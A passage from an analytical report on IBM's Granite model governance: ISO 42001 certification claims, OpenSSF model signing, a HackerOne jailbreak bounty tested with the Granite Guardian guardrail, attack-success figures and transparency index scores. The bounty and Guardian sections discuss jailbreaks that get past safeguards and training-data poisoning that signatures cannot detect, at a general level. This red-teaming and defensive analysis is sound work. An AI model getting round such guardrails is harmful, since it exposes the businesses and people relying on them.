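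The other company is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer whose Jamba models are Mamba-transformer hybrids like most of Granite 4.0, according to Money20/20's *AI21 Labs* profile. AI21 Labs stated in its *ISO 42001* announcement that its certificate covered its "entire expanded product portfolio", including the Jamba models. It was out by 23 November 2024, when Plushcap's *ISO 42001* page had indexed a copy. The announcement does not name a certification body or mention accreditation.

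Jamba was already open by then, as AI21 had released the first Jamba model in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, a licence as permissive as Granite's. Calcalist's *AI21 unveils upgraded long-context Jamba models for enterprises* reported that AI21 later released Jamba 1.5 Large and Mini as open models too. AI21's own licence for these models restricts commercial use by larger companies, so they are open-weight but not open source in the usual sense.

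Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Its Claude models are closed, so this doesn't contradict IBM's claim, which covers only open models. Schellman had therefore certified a leading language-model developer, with ANAB accreditation, more than eight months before it certified IBM.

| Company | Date | Certification body | Accreditation | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
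| Alibaba Cloud | 28 August 2024 | CQC, with IQNET | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI21 Labs | Announced by 23 November 2024 | Not named | Not stated | All products, including Jamba |
| Anthropic | Announced 13 January 2025 | Schellman | ANAB | Anthropic's AI management system |
| IBM | September or early October 2025 | Schellman | Accredited | Management system for Granite language models |

"First open models" is the weakest of the claims. Strictly, nobody has certified any models under this standard. If the phrase means the first open models whose developer had a certified management system covering them, AI21 was about ten months ahead of IBM. AI21's certificate may not have been accredited, but IBM did not limit its claim to accredited certificates in the launch post.

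The word "major" in the headline might exclude AI21, a much smaller company, but it can't exclude Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud has reported over 600 million downloads of its open-source Qwen models, and Gauthier and Leist put Granite's at more than 30 million. The headline is about the developer, so on a plain reading Alibaba Cloud's certificate contradicts it. IBM can defend the headline only by adding that the certificate must cover the development of the open models. Whether the claim then holds depends on the scope of Alibaba Cloud's certificate, which is unstated.

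From the public record, IBM appears to be the first developer to announce an accredited certificate specifically for managing an open-source family of language models. Even this narrower claim could be wrong if Alibaba Cloud's certificate was accredited and its scope was Qwen.

Companies often claim to be first by adding qualifications until no competitor fits. AI21 called itself the first "AI-building company" with the certificate, which is doubtful given Alibaba Cloud's certificate. AWS called itself the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate, and the word "accredited" may rule out Alibaba Cloud. Desai's "one of the first" is the version to repeat because it needs no such qualification.

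## Signed checkpoints, the bug bounty and the reception of IBM's measures

Companies can use IBM's signatures, but not the certificate, to check that the files they download are the ones IBM published. They need this check because nobody can spot a malicious change by reading billions of parameters. Google (2025), urging developers to sign their models, called a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and warned that some models also come with code, which an attacker could alter too.

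### How IBM signs a checkpoint

IBM signs Granite with model-signing, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and several technology companies. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the file format and thanked contributors from IBM, among others. Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the checkpoint. A hash is a short number calculated from the file's entire contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
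2. It writes all the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. IBM publishes the result next to the model as a file named model.sig.
4. The user runs the same tool on the downloaded files. It recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the identity of the signer.

The identity check relies on Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so IBM has no permanent key for a thief to steal. Sigstore also records each signature in a log, where a company can look for signatures it did not authorise, such as a rogue employee's. Users can still verify a model after the certificate expires.

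If someone changes one byte in H-Small's 64 GB of weights, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. An attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then IBM's signature wouldn't match it. The attacker could also sign the altered model with their own identity, which would produce a valid signature under the wrong name. IBM therefore tells users to confirm that the signer was an IBM email account called Granite.Preview. They need to get that name from IBM itself, since a fake download page could supply a fake name.

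IBM's instructions are more cautious than the launch post, describing signing as "an experimental feature" that may change in ways that break existing uses. Checking signatures is also optional, and the sample code on the Hugging Face page for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* loads the model without doing so. Sigstore's developers want sites like Hugging Face to check signatures when someone uploads a model and display the result, which would help the many users who will never run the tool themselves.

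### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves safely. If somebody had slipped harmful documents into the training data without IBM noticing, IBM would still have signed the resulting model, and it would pass the check. OpenSSF is working with an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add details such as training data sources to the signed record. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which it approved three days before the Granite 4.0 release, presents model signing as a first step towards such records. Even then, the information about training data would still come from the developer.

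Signatures also stop working once anyone converts the model. Many people run compressed copies, in which each parameter takes up fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. In its disclosure form for Stanford CRFM, IBM named Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio as the main sources of Granite downloads, and said that Ollama supplies a 4-bit version by default. Compression rewrites the weight files, so the original model.sig no longer matches. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that makes such copies of Granite and publishes them separately, and each copy would need its own signature.

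Copies from other uploaders, such as Unsloth's *granite-4.0-1b*, have a similar problem. A check against IBM's signature fails even if the uploader has edited only the description file and left the weights unchanged. A user who wants both assurance and a smaller model can download IBM's original, verify it and then compress it.

### Whether signing was new

Soule and Bergmann called signing "our new practice", which means only that it was new to IBM. TechRepublic went further, reporting that, according to IBM, the Granite 4.0 models were the first in the world to be certified and cryptographically signed. If that means the first signed models, it is wrong. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, about six months before Granite 4.0. Nvidia uses the same OpenSSF format, and the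 article's example is a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. TechRepublic's sentence could also mean the first models with both a certificate and a signature, which is harder to disprove but less impressive.

IBM appears to have continued signing its Granite models. On its product page *Granite*, which features Granite 4.1, IBM advertises the models as "Cryptographically signed". IBM also states on its trust page that signatures on Granite language models let users verify their origin. Its subsidiary Red Hat provides instructions for checking Red Hat's own signatures on Granite models with a different tool.

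### The bug bounty

IBM set up its bug bounty to find weaknesses in how the models behave. As IBM Research explains in *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, HackerOne invites selected researchers to look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. IBM Research says the "up to $100,000" announced in the launch post is the total for all findings, which the post had left unclear. IBM told Stanford CRFM that this amount would cover the first year. Neither IBM nor HackerOne announced how much it would pay for a single finding.

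In the bug bounty, researchers attack Granite with Granite Guardian switched on. Guardian is a separate guardrail model that screens prompts and answers for risk. IBM reasons that businesses should be running Guardian anyway, so it would learn little from an attack that Guardian already stops. Because the bounty tests the two models together, its results would be less informative about Granite used without Guardian.

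IBM already had a scheme for reporting harmful answers from its products, but adversarial attacks were out of scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that jailbreaks were often out of scope in the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The Granite bounty pays for these attacks, although IBM planned to exclude commonly reported ones so that researchers would look for new ones. Anthropic has also run an invitation-only bounty through HackerOne. In HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic says it has a narrower focus on universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects, especially weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. IBM's programme was to start with any harmful answer that gets past Guardian.

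When a researcher's attack succeeds, IBM uses it and the model's answer to generate synthetic training data, artificial examples that teach later models to respond better. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes the method IBM uses for other safety gaps. Staff write a policy on how the model should handle a sensitive subject, and software uses it to generate many questions and suitable answers. IBM had about 80 such policies. The bounty is one way to get more diverse examples. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, said that these require a human, while synthetic data works well when examples need to vary only slightly.

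This approach improves the next model, but IBM can't update a checkpoint that a company has already downloaded. The company stays exposed until it installs a newer version of Granite or Guardian. A signature doesn't help, because the old files still pass verification.

The bug bounty most likely started in late September or autumn 2025, but the exact date is unclear. IBM had planned to begin in summer 2025. On 4 September, IBM still stated in its general policy on HackerOne that it did not take part in bug bounties. On 26 September, it added that some teams might set up "limited awards programs for special purposes". HackerOne announced in an undated post that testing would begin "in the coming weeks", and by 2 October Soule and Bergmann were calling the partnership recent. IBM reported in its in-house publication that the programme had launched.

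Neither company seems to have published any results since then, and there appears to be no public count of researchers, successful jailbreaks or payments. Companies often keep such findings private, so this doesn't mean that the programme failed. But outsiders can't tell how many serious weaknesses the researchers found or whether IBM fixed them.

### Granite Guardian and the 0.03% figure

Guardian checks for hateful or biased language, jailbreak attempts and made-up answers, including answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The best independent evidence of how well it works is GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the top four Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, ahead of models from Nvidia and Meta at 82% or less. IBM had trained these early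 versions only on English data.

The 8B version of Guardian also needs 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 6 GB for H-Micro, the model it might be guarding. IBM cut one version to 5B parameters, which made it 1.4 times as fast without losing accuracy, but it still needs 10 GB. IBM's example of a 3B model running in 4 GB leaves no room for either version. IBM also offers lighter filters, including some that detect only hateful, abusive or profane language.

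In its bounty announcement, IBM Research reports that attacks on a Granite model running with Guardian succeed 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a standard framework for testing whether attacks can draw harmful answers from a model. This rate is plausible even though Guardian makes mistakes, because an attack has to get past both models. For example, if Guardian missed 5% of attacks and Granite answered 2% of those harmfully, the overall rate would be 0.1%.

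IBM doesn't say which Granite model or which version of Guardian it tested, which attacks it used, or how many attempts it made. It also doesn't say how often Guardian blocked harmless requests. Without that figure, a low attack success rate means little, because a guardrail that blocked every request would score 0%. The figure is especially important to IBM's customers, because a bank or hospital has legitimate reasons to ask about fraud or drug overdoses.

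Even if the figure is right, it covers a fixed set of known attacks, while real attackers can invent new ones and keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.03% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure. The figure is decent evidence that Guardian stops familiar attacks. The bounty would be a better test of unfamiliar ones if IBM published the results.

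IBM also pays two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some Granite models before release. They report their results to IBM, which told Stanford CRFM that it has no control over them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

IBM's strongest outside endorsement is for its openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023, consists of 100 questions about what a developer discloses, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, and the lowest scorers, Midjourney and xAI, got 14 each.

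| Subject | Points available | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing | 34 | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model itself, its risks and its release | 30 | 28 | 13.8 |
| Use of the model and its effects | 36 | 33 | 17.8 |

IBM earned these points for Granite 3.3, its main model in May 2025, rather than for Granite 4.0. IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, which include the engineering association IEEE, and one of two to say what its model cost. It said Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

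The index gives points for publishing a standard regardless of how strict it is, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. For example, IBM got a point for disclosing that it holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on the AttaQ safety test. By IBM's figures, Granite 4.1 8B scored 81.19 out of 100, so if IBM still applies that rule, the model passed by 1.19 points. That margin is useful to buyers, who can calculate it only because IBM published the threshold.

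IBM got five of its 95 points for stating that it had no data on how outsiders use Granite or on how many people use its own products that contain it. The researchers give every company credit for such statements, and admitting a gap is better than hiding it, but a reader might assume that IBM had disclosed 95 pieces of information.

IBM's index score also overlaps with its other measures. IBM earned the point for third-party access to training data partly because Schellman had that access during the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It earned the bug bounty point partly by describing the HackerOne programme, which had not yet started. A buyer who treats the certificate, the bounty and the index as three separate reasons to trust Granite therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

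IBM scored 64 in 2024, according to Nemko Digital, but the researchers rewrote the index before IBM scored 95. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same and 55 were completely new, so the rise doesn't measure how much more open IBM became. It is still impressive, since the questions had become stricter and the average score had fallen from 58.

One of the five points IBM missed was for measuring how many benchmark questions also appeared in the training data. Such overlap can raise a model's score without making it more capable. No other company got this point either. IBM said it would include the measurement in a technical report on Granite 4 in summer 2025, but the European Open Source AI Index still listed a Granite 4.0 paper as forthcoming.

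The two indexes also seem to disagree about code. Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only company to release code for training and running its model, whereas the European index found no training code for H-Small. The two indexes covered different models, and the transparency index accepts representative code that differs from the developer's internal code. The European finding is the relevant one for someone who wants to rebuild Granite 4.0 exactly.

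### Press, analysts and customers

Journalists mostly repeated IBM's account of its governance measures. TechRepublic attributed to IBM the claim of being first, but the National CIO Review's *IBM’s Path with Granite 4.0 to Balance Security and Scale* stated as fact that the certification was "currently unique among open LLMs", although AI21 Labs already had a certificate. No outlet seems to have compared IBM's claims with AI21's certificate or Nvidia's signatures, or to have asked later what the bounty had found.

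Much of the praise came from companies with a commercial interest. TechRepublic quoted Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calling the certification "a major milestone", and said Schellman had "assisted IBM with the certification". Schellman was in fact the auditor, and it benefits when more companies want the certificate. Nemko Digital, which called the certificate a sign of IBM's commitment to transparency, is also in the certification business. HackerOne praised the bounty that it runs. These interests don't make the praise false, but the assessment by Wan and colleagues is more useful because it compared IBM with twelve other companies and published its criteria.

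Open-source advocates said little about the certificate, the signatures or the bounty. Their main contribution is the European index, which covers what IBM releases rather than how IBM manages or protects it. Customers have said equally little, and neither of the early testers, EY and Lockheed Martin, seems to have said publicly that these measures influenced its decision.

IBM has been open about the commercial purpose of these measures. Kate Soule told IBM's in-house publication that she hoped a certified model would make businesses feel able to rely on open source. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, told IBM Research that the pitch to customers was "Here is how the sausage is made."

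There is no good public evidence that the pitch has worked. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it can't see how outsiders use Granite, even on its own watsonx.ai platform. The customer results it offered, such as a 220% increase in match reports at the US Open tennis tournament, are about usefulness and predate Granite 4.0. Download counts wouldn't show whether the pitch worked either, because IBM introduced the signatures, the certificate and the bounty at about the same time as new models. IBM's sales staff may know how often buyers ask about these measures, but the company doesn't appear to have published anything on it.
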